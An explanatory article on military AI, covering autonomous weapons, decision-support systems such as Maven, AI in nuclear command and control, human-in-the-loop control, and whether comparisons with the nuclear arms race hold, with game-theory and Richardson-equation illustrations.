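# AI weapons and the nuclear arms race: the comparison, the case for human control, and the case for military AI

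## AI weapons and the nuclear arms race: the background

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed a person's eye or judgement, such as recognising a tank in drone footage, flying an aircraft or choosing which of many targets to strike first. The United States, China and Russia are investing heavily in it, as are smaller powers including Israel, India, Turkey and Ukraine. Politicians, researchers and arms makers often compare this competition with the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. An arms race usually means a contest in which rivals build up arms faster than they otherwise would, each in response to the other. People who make the comparison draw opposite lessons from it, and some specialists think the comparison itself is misleading.

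### Three kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The official wording, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes weapons that an operator can override, provided they need no further input to attack. By this definition, autonomous weapons predate the current AI boom. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably autonomous. Newer systems try to recognise harder targets, such as trucks, which don't reveal themselves by transmitting as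 radars do. The V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, reportedly uses AI to find, choose and strike targets even where jamming has cut the radio link to its operator.

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or plans, but leaves the formal decision to people. The best-known example is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because it was collecting more drone footage and satellite imagery than its analysts could look at. The software company Palantir has run it since 2019. *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, an April 2026 New York Times article, describes a demonstration in which an officer clicked on a row of white trucks outside a warehouse. Within seconds, the software suggested a weapon, calculated the fuel and ammunition needed, and produced a strike plan. Maven helped generate thousands of targets in the opening weeks of the American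 campaign against Iran in early 2026. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, cautioned in the same article that accounts of Maven's abilities may be overstated, and that much of the advantage came from the volume of data and the skill of the people using it. Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but it may shape far more strikes than any autonomous weapon now in use.

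AI in nuclear command and control is the most secret of the three. Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state manages its nuclear weapons and orders their use. It must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use, and never otherwise. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces automation in this field to the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to turn radar data into aircraft tracks. By the 1970s satellites were automatically detecting the heat of missile launches. The US Missile Defense Agency has since experimented with AI that separates real missile trajectories from clutter, a task close to the early-warning work on which a president's decision would depend.

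It is hard to establish how much further this has gone. Hays finds no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of the nuclear system. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) assume that AI mostly does supporting jobs such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring. The organisations involved are very secretive, so this remains an assumption. The public record is also uneven. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) found that the United States publishes by far the most on the subject, with China a distant second.

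### In, on and out of the loop

People who discuss control over these systems usually ask whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The loop is the series of steps from noticing a target to attacking it, which soldiers call the kill chain.

Phalanx is a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 and that has defended its ships against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. According to the Navy's description, quoted in *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Phalanx can autonomously search the sky, detect an object, evaluate whether it is a threat, track it, decide to fire, fire, and check whether the target is destroyed. The human's role depends on what happens just before the gun fires.

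A sailor is in the loop if the gun fires only after the sailor approves the shot. The Patriot air-defence system works this way. According to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, it can select a target by itself, but a person has to press a "Confirm" button before it engages.

A sailor is "on the loop" when the gun fires by itself unless the sailor, who is watching, stops it. Navies accept this because they have little time to react. A missile travelling just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in a little over three seconds, and several may arrive together. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that a human normally controls Phalanx directly, but the operator switches it to automatic when there are more threats than a person can track and engage.

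If nobody is watching, or the sailor cannot stop the gun, the human is out of the loop. The V2U reportedly works this way once it loses its radio link. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a 2015 Human Rights Watch report also applied "out-of-the-loop" to weapons with a human supervisor whose supervision is so limited that it hardly counts.

The same hardware can be used in any of these ways. Anduril, an American weapons start-up, makes a drone called the Altius that could plausibly carry out a whole attack alone, and markets it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which Just Security points out would put the operator in the loop. An inspector therefore could not tell from the hardware alone how an army intends to use an Altius.

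Whether a human is "in the loop" also depends on where the loop begins and ends. With the AMRAAM, a widely used air-to-air missile, the pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and launches. The missile flies to the expected area, switches on its own radar, finds a target and steers into it. *Principles into Practice* observes that the human is in the loop if the loop means the decision to launch, but out of it if the loop means the missile's guidance. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, would drop the term because he thinks it suggests a continuous human oversight that even ordinary guided weapons have never had. He would ask instead whether an accountable person made an informed decision to use force. Many governments and campaigners prefer to call for "meaningful human control", which means that people must understand, direct and be able to stop each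 use of force well enough to answer for it, though they disagree about what that requires in practice.

### The nuclear arms race in outline

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August, destroying much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly, and within months President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design in 1955. Long-range missiles then cut the warning of an attack from hours to about half an hour.

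The American stockpile peaked in the late 1960s at roughly 31,000 warheads, but the Soviet stockpile kept growing for two more decades. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate that the world total reached about 70,300 in 1986. Most of the decline since then happened in the 1990s. Kristensen and Korda put the total at about 12,187 in January 2026, with the United States and Russia holding almost 86 per cent. The total is still falling, but only because those two countries are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for military use rose by about 130 over the previous year, to 9,745.

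The arsenals grew so large partly because each country feared a surprise attack. If one country could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, it might be tempted to do so in a crisis. The rival, knowing this, would be tempted to fire first. The remedy was second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Both countries hid missiles in submarines and buried others in hardened silos, and the Americans kept bombers ready to take off at short notice. Both countries also built more weapons than they expected to need, since many might not survive an attack.

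Under mutual assured destruction, both sides have a secure second strike, so neither can attack without being destroyed in return. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, used the term "assured destruction" for the retaliation that American forces had to be able to inflict. The strategist Donald Brennan, a critic, supplied the acronym MAD. Supporters credit mutual assured destruction with crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It also means that a missile shield can look like preparation for an attack, because a country that could block retaliation might feel free to strike. Mutual assured destruction did not by itself stop the arms buildup, and the world's arsenals peaked many years after both superpowers could be sure of retaliating.

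Limits came through treaties, of which these are the main ones:

- The Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, leaving only underground tests.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) bound states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and bound all its parties to pursue disarmament talks in good faith.
- The SALT I interim agreement (1972) froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles.
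- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) restricted missile defences, so that each superpower stayed exposed to the other's retaliation, until the United States withdrew in 2002.
- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and lapsed in 2019.
- START I (1991) cut long-range nuclear forces and let each side inspect the other's sites.
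- New START (2010) capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

The United States and Russia are therefore competing over military AI at a time when no treaty limits the size of their nuclear arsenals.

### Three positions on the comparison

One camp takes the nuclear arms race as a warning and calls for restraint. In 2017, a set of AI principles drawn up at Asilomar in California stated that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, collected researchers' reasons for agreeing. Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, likened the result of such a race to "very cheap and easily accessible nuclear weapons". Toby Walsh, who led a 2015 open letter for a ban that more than 20,000 people signed, feared that armies would field crude systems unable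 to tell fighters from civilians. Dan Weld of the University of Washington also hoped to avoid a race but doubted the principle, because each side can claim that it is only making its weapons more accurate. The debate has since extended to the use of AI in nuclear decisions. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that AI will leave less time for human judgement and may present leaders with a set of machine-generated options. He considers a human in the loop of any nuclear launch necessary but not sufficient. He also wants the nuclear powers to hold technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" against escalation, and their militaries to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations.

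Others accept the parallel with the nuclear arms race and conclude that their own side must build faster. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told The New York Times that Russia, China and the United States are all building AI arms as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction". He argues that weapons that deter well enough make wars between great powers less likely. By this reasoning, the danger is in falling behind. Luckey sells such weapons, but people well outside the industry share his view. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered every branch of the armed forces to adopt AI and told them to "accelerate like hell". Those who favour restraint and those who favour speed agree that a race has begun or soon will, and disagree largely about whether a rival would keep an agreement.

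People who hold the third view reject the parallel. They see AI as a general-purpose technology that armies adopt as they once adopted radios or computers. "We don't talk about an electricity arms race," Horowitz told The New York Times. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask how to stop military AI. It is more useful to ask whether a particular system works, who is accountable for it, and whether it leaves people better informed. Jack Shanahan, the general who helped create Maven, says the military had so much data that it faced a problem it "could not solve without A.I." Some Chinese scholars have expressed a similar hope for AI in nuclear affairs. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University which argued that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when nuclear-armed states distrust one another and have to guess at intentions.

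Few of these people fit one position neatly. Shanahan also says that the race he helped to start keeps him awake, because each side suspects the other of hiding something and may rush out weapons it has not tested. Horowitz sees no need for a human in the loop of every weapon, but thinks requiring one arguably makes sense for nuclear weapons. Legislators mix the positions too. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same draft requires that operators be able to intervene and shut the systems down, and forbids using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It does not forbid using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand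 had proposed banning in a separate bill eight days earlier.

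## What people mean when they compare AI weapons with nuclear weapons

People who compare AI weapons with nuclear weapons may be warning of a danger, urging their country to build AI weapons, promising that these weapons will keep the peace, or proposing nuclear institutions to copy. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the others, because each depends on a different part of nuclear history and a different similarity between the two technologies.

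### What an argument from analogy needs

Someone who argues from analogy sees that two things share a feature and concludes that a further property of one will belong to the other too. The number of shared features matters much less than whether the shared feature produces that property. For instance, scientists with misgivings helped to create both nuclear weapons and AI, and journalists often compare the heads of AI companies with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. But the scientists' misgivings neither caused the nuclear arms race nor prevented a third world war, so this resemblance gives no reason to expect AI to do either. Nuclear weapons probably deter attacks because each side knows that the other's retaliation would destroy it. If AI weapons gave each side the same knowledge, we could reasonably expect them to deter attacks too.

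The philosopher Mary Hesse added, in an influential account from the 1960s, that the two things being compared must not differ in anything the result depended on. Few states could make enriched uranium or plutonium, which helps explain why only nine have nuclear weapons today. A treaty meant to limit AI weapons to equally few states would need a similar bottleneck.

Set out as premises and conclusions, the four arguments look like this:

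| Argument | Premise about nuclear weapons | Premise about AI | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Governments failed to agree on control in the 1940s, and a dangerous arms race followed | AI weapons are at a similar early stage | Governments should agree on limits now |
| Call to build | The United States was right to build the bomb before a hostile power could | Hostile powers are building military AI and will not stop | The United States should build faster |
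| Deterrence | Fear of destruction has kept the nuclear powers from full-scale war with one another | AI weapons can make war just as unattractive | Building them makes war between great powers less likely |
| Model for governance | Inspectors, regulators and treaties have contained the dangers of nuclear technology | AI is useful and dangerous in a similar way | Governments should set up similar bodies and treaties |

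### The warning

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They described such weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, and thought a global arms race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pressed ahead with them. But they expected autonomous weapons to spread like the Kalashnikov rifle, becoming cheap and available everywhere, because unlike nuclear weapons they require no rare materials. The successful treaties they cited were also mostly non-nuclear. Chemists and biologists had backed the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and physicists had backed bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space.

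Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, made the comparison much more forcefully. His government held a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, which 144 states attended. "This is the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation," he told them, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*. He wanted rules to keep decisions over life and death in human hands, and he warned that time for preventive action was running out. Tirone (2024), in *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes*, explains that Oppenheimer helped to invent the bomb and then campaigned for controls on its spread.

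That campaign failed. In 1946 Oppenheimer helped write an American proposal for an international body to own the world's dangerous nuclear materials and plants. The United States presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports two explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

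This history supports Schallenberg's sense that governments can miss a chance. Zaidi and Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951 great powers seriously discussed ideas that would normally have looked naive. It gives less support to his urgency, because the treaties that limited nuclear weapons came later, when both superpowers already had large arsenals. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. The nuclear record shows that limits can still come late, but also that waiting is dangerous, since the world's arsenals kept growing for nearly two decades after that treaty.

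It is also unclear whether 2024 was early. Tirone's report from Vienna describes algorithms and drones already helping military planners in Ukraine and Gaza decide what to hit. Delegates were discussing weapons and software in use, whereas the scientists who first tried to restrain the bomb did so before anyone had built one.

The states at the conference broadly agreed on the aim but on little about how to achieve it. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, found that most of them, including Brazil, Egypt, Germany and Pakistan, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty. Others, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Turkey, preferred to continue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a single state can block a decision. Even Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who designed the conference, told Tirone that classical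 arms control, the approach used for nuclear weapons, doesn't work here because the problem is a combination of technologies with civilian uses and not a single weapons system. He suggested that countries might have to make do with export controls and existing humanitarian law.

### The call to build

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, had used Oppenheimer for the opposite purpose nine months earlier. In "Our Oppenheimer Moment", a newspaper essay of July 2023, he recalled Albert Einstein's 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, and argued for equally quick action on AI. He wrote that America's adversaries would not stop to debate the ethics of military AI, and he criticised software engineers who refused to work for the armed forces. He accepted that the technology was dangerous and wanted barriers between AI programs and systems such as power grids.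 His company was already running Maven, so he had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

American officials soon adopted similar language. In its 2024 report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Neither the commission nor Wright was speaking only of weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) cites both statements as signs of how common the comparison has become in government.

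The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent, because its scientists were racing an opponent who had largely dropped out. Many joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found papers showing that Germany was not close to building one, but the work went on, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. An opinion writer for Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, cites this history to reject the idea that outpacing rivals brings safety.

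The objection is weaker than it sounds when applied to China, because China's programme is real, and those who want to build AI weapons have a better-founded fear than the physicists of 1944 did. The New York Times reported that Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown researcher, analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement documents and found systems that mirrored American ones.

The benefit of winning an AI race is less clear. The Manhattan Project had a definite end, a working bomb, which gave the United States a monopoly for four years. Military AI improves step by step, and a better targeting program this year doesn't guarantee a better one next year. Governments also control less of the work. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, accepts that a race is under way, as there was a race to master fission, but thinks it too late for governments to monopolise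 the technology. Both points weaken the case for a single secret crash programme, but not the case for spending more on research, which can rest on a different reading of the same history. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, published in The National Interest in September 2025, treats talent and steady research funding as the project's real lessons, and warns that China is applying them while the United States risks forgetting them.

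### Deterrence

Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, claims that AI weapons can prevent wars between great powers. His argument draws on how the Cold War ended rather than on the origins of the nuclear bomb. New York Times reporters explain the reasoning that if both sides know what the weapons can do, neither will risk a war.

Luckey's phrase "mutually assured destruction" describes this poorly. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, where the attacker expects unbearable retaliation, from deterrence by denial, where the attacker expects to fail. Nuclear deterrence works mainly by punishment, and no drone or targeting system now in use could inflict comparable punishment by itself.

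AI weapons could plausibly deter by denial. If thousands of cheap autonomous drones could sink an invasion fleet, a government might decide not to send one. This is a serious argument for buying such drones, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with nuclear weapons. But this kind of deterrence depends more on the attacker's judgement than nuclear deterrence does. A leader can easily see that a few nuclear explosions in major cities would be a disaster, but has to estimate how a battle would go to see that an invasion would fail. Governments have often started wars after getting that estimate wrong.

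Luckey's argument also requires each side to know what the other's weapons can do, and at present they know rather little. The New York Times found it unclear which country was furthest ahead, since many programmes are still in research and development and governments keep the budgets secret. Spies and satellites can count missile silos fairly well, but they can't measure how accurate a targeting program will be. The newspaper's reporters also object that deterrence assumes rational decisions, while AI weapons are built to act faster than people can reason. Whether AI weapons would deter at all and whether that deterrence would stay stable in a crisis are separate questions.

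### A model for governance

People who want to copy nuclear institutions mostly want them for AI companies, not armies. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) recount two of the best-known proposals. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material into bombs. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested something like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American nuclear power stations. More recently, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and wrote that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants.

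These institutions do different jobs, and only some of them deal with weapons. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon complain that AI thinkers move freely between two kinds of checking. IAEA inspectors check whether a country's civilian nuclear programme is what its government says it is. Under an arms control treaty, rival states check each other's weapons against agreed limits, sometimes through intrusive inspections and sometimes only from a distance. An agency modelled on the IAEA might therefore suit AI companies or the computers they use. States that wanted to cap each other's autonomous weapons would learn more from a treaty such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites.

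Michael Horowitz, who compares AI with electricity, rejects the nuclear model outright. He and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI's uses across the whole economy make governing it fundamentally different. Hesse's condition applies here. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium because it has few uses and most people have no reason to own any. Software that recognises objects in pictures is widely used, and most of it has nothing to do with war. The objection is weaker against a rule about how armies may use AI, because such a rule would not restrict civilian software.

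### Weapons and superintelligence

Much of the nuclear language in AI debates refers to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. Experts and officials regularly compare its possible arrival with the birth of nuclear weapons, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They may be right, but the risks of superintelligence do not show that attack drones are comparable to nuclear warheads.

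AI plays a different role in each of the two comparisons, though they can sound almost identical. In Luckey's argument, AI weapons are the deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose 2025 proposal Hatz describes, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They suggest that states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure a rival would need to build it. The remedies differ too, since limits on the most advanced chips might slow the training of the largest models but would hardly stop an army from putting a small image-recognition program on a drone.

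Some specialists think nuclear war is the wrong comparison even for AI in general. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), proposes comparing AI to nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that might follow a nuclear war, rather than to the explosions themselves. It warns that the image of sudden catastrophe encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

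### Whether the analogy is worth keeping

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed what scholars do with the comparison in practice. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up the reference lists of the works she chose. She kept 43 that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and that explicitly drew on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. They fell into four problem areas:

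- Early development of the technology. Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and concluded that secrecy would not give AI developers much extra time for safety work.
- International security and strategy. Stafford and colleagues combined the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the economics of patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
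- International institutions and agreements. Many writers discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of them stress how hard software is to monitor.
- Domestic safety regulation. Wasil and colleagues borrow a principle from nuclear power, under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below a threshold set in advance.

Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ greatly. Nuclear strategists' vocabulary for deterrence and stability lets people describe AI competition precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. A failure such as the Baruch Plan can serve as a warning. If a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, it is useful to find out why. Because governments once seriously considered handing the bomb to an international body, people can propose equally ambitious controls on AI without being dismissed at once.

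Her sample limits what this shows. She chose works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so it isn't surprising that their writers found some. She left out works arguing that existing international law should cover AI weapons or decision-support systems, which are a large part of the debate about military AI. She also reviewed how writers use the analogy without testing whether their advice was good. More importantly, the uses she defends are mostly ways of finding questions. The idea of second-strike capability helps an analyst ask whether AI could expose submarines, but answering that takes evidence about sensors and submarines. Schallenberg, Karp and Luckey each want nuclear history to support a prediction or a policy, which requires a close causal likeness between nuclear weapons and AI that Hatz's uses don't need.

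Writing in September 2026, Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and that analysts have neglected command and control, safety and the Manhattan Project framing. On command and control, she compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can also make a decision that affects millions of people. She thinks the analogy helps where it draws attention to how much power one person holds. But she also points out that a nuclear launch kills directly, whereas the harm from a released AI model comes later, when other people misuse it.

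She supports this with a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay by Panda and Christopher David LaRoche on the trouble with the analogy. They argue that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. This is a strong objection to treating chatbots like bombs, but it applies less well to weapons, which armies don't usually release to the public. Maven is somewhere between the two because it is a military system that in early 2026 contained a version of Claude, a commercial AI model made by Anthropic.

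LaRoche and Panda still draw some lessons from nuclear history. In their podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), they argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. Panda, writing with McKeon, also thinks nuclear experience offers useful guidance on verification, the work of checking that others are keeping an agreement. They write that technology limited what nuclear inspectors could do, but that the main obstacles were political.

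## Whether the military AI competition is an arms race

Armies are plainly competing over AI, but most scholars call a competition an "arms race" only if each side is reacting to the other and arms or spending are growing faster than normal. The United States and China do react to each other's AI weapons. It is much less clear whether their spending is growing abnormally fast, and the answer for the United States depends on money that Congress has so far been unwilling to approve.

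### The tests

The political scientist Michael Wallace set out an influential definition of an arms race in 1979. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, applied it to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). By his account, Wallace required military spending to grow abnormally fast in two or more countries at once, because of military pressure from the rival rather than domestic politics. The countries must also have roughly comparable forces and defence policies that depend heavily on each other.

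Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10 and can reach 20 or 25 per cent. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for unusually rapid growth. The standard examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

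Whether higher military spending is a sign of an arms race depends on its cause, because armies also spend more when they replace old equipment or fight a war. The Pentagon is modernising if it buys drones because it saw them work in Ukraine, but if it buys them because China has them, and China responds by buying more, the two countries are starting to race.

### The security dilemma

Countries that want only to be safe can still end up arming against each other, because one state's measures for its own safety can make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. For example, a government might buy autonomous drones to protect its coast. A neighbour sees that the same drones could sink its ships, so it buys some too. Both have then spent money without becoming safer.

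Robert Jervis wrote the classic account of the security dilemma in 1978. Charles Glaser later pointed out that making a rival less safe is not always a mistake, since it may deter the rival from attacking. The damage comes from the rival's response. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly for fear of French research, and soldiers on both sides suffered without either army gaining much.

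Game theorists often describe such a contest as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses one to set out the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every intellectual field. The paper's numbers work equally well for two countries deciding whether to build autonomous weapons. A higher number means a better result for that country, and the basic argument depends only on the order of the numbers.

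| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by building in either case, and the same is true of B. Both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

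A would gain by breaking a promise to hold back even if it were certain that B would keep the same promise. Restraint can still be the better choice if the countries face the same decision every year and each stops holding back once the other cheats. A country that cheats then gains 1 point in the first year and loses 1 point in every later year, so a country that values each year at least half as much as the one before should keep its promise. But this works only if the rival notices the cheating, which is hard when the weapon's most important part is software.

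Now suppose that building alone brings only 2 points instead of 4, perhaps because the rival soon copies the weapon.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A builds** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare on his own. A's best reply is now to hold back if B holds back and to build if B builds.

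Here, trust is enough for both countries to hold back. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A on average, while building is worth 2 whatever B does. A should therefore hold back if p is above two thirds. Nobody has to punish cheating, because a country that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by cheating. But even a peaceful government will build if it puts the probability at 60 per cent, and its rival may build for the same reason.

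Much therefore depends on what a lead in military AI is worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think people overestimate the benefit of reaching general intelligence first, and they cut the payoff from racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. The commentator Charles Ferguson values a lead in AI weapons much more highly. He thinks the United States lost its 2026 war with Iran because it lacked AI-enabled drones, and could have won by deploying tens of thousands of them a day. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) also argues that nobody could reliably verify a ban. If he is right on both points, the contest is close to a prisoner's dilemma, and talks that only build trust will not stop it.

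### Richardson's equations

The payoff tables treat building as a single decision. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, wanted to describe how a build-up develops over time. He used two equations, in which x and y are the two countries' levels of arms:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left-hand side is how fast a country's arms are growing. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while m and n measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The constants g and h stand for whatever would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons, such as a grievance or an ambition. They are negative if the countries are friendly towards each other.

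The build-up levels off if mn is greater than ab, which means that cost restrains the two countries more than fear drives them. Suppose that m and n are both 2, g and h are both 10, and neither country starts with any arms. If a and b are both 1, then mn is 4 and ab is 1, so each country levels off at 10 units, where fear adds 10, grievance adds 10 and cost takes away 20. If a and b are both 3, then ab is 9 and the build-up never levels off.

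| Years since the start | Each country's arms when a = b = 1 | Each country's arms when a = b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 191 |

Goodwill can reverse the second case. If g and h are both −10, two countries that start with 9 units each will disarm, but they will race if they start with 11 each. As in the stag hunt, the outcome depends on their starting point as well as on what they want.

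Nobody can estimate these numbers for military AI, because that would take years of reliable figures for both sides, and governments don't publish them. The equations still help sort the evidence, because they separate a country's reaction to its rival's arms (the a and b terms), which is the only part that can produce a spiral, from its other reasons for arming (g and h).

### Who is reacting to whom

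The clearest case of a reaction began at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, where China displayed drones that could fly into battle alongside fighter jets. American officials told The New York Times that the Pentagon then concluded its own combat drones were lagging and pressed American companies to speed up. In March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, Anduril began making a similar aircraft, the Fury, at a factory in Ohio. One defence official described the early start as part of an effort to close the gap.

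The parade sped up work on the Fury but did not start it, since the US Air Force had chosen Anduril to develop the aircraft in 2024. Speeding up that work still fits the definition of an arms race, in which rivals build up faster than they otherwise would. There is also evidence that China reacts to the United States. Emelia Probasco's study of Chinese military procurement found an attempt to reproduce the Joint Fires Network, an American system that lets a sensor in one part of the world direct a weapon in another. Intelligence officials told The New York Times that China, Russia and the United States all watch one another's factories and arms deals to work out what the others are building.

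Russia's programmes are harder to explain as a reaction to America. In 2014 its military planners set a goal of making 30 per cent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. Russia tested an armed robotic vehicle in Syria in 2018, but the vehicle lost its signal and missed its targets. Russia has made most of its progress since 2022, in the war with Ukraine. The Lancet, an attack drone that once needed a human pilot, can now do some of its own targeting.

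Russia and Ukraine react to each other faster than any other pair of countries. According to Ferguson, Ukraine makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, and its engineers revise their designs within weeks as conditions at the front change. Scholars usually look for arms races in peacetime, since countries at war arm anyway, but this war shows the same pattern of move and countermove. Most of the weapons the two countries are racing to build are not autonomous, however. Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that people still steered most of the drones at the front by remote control.

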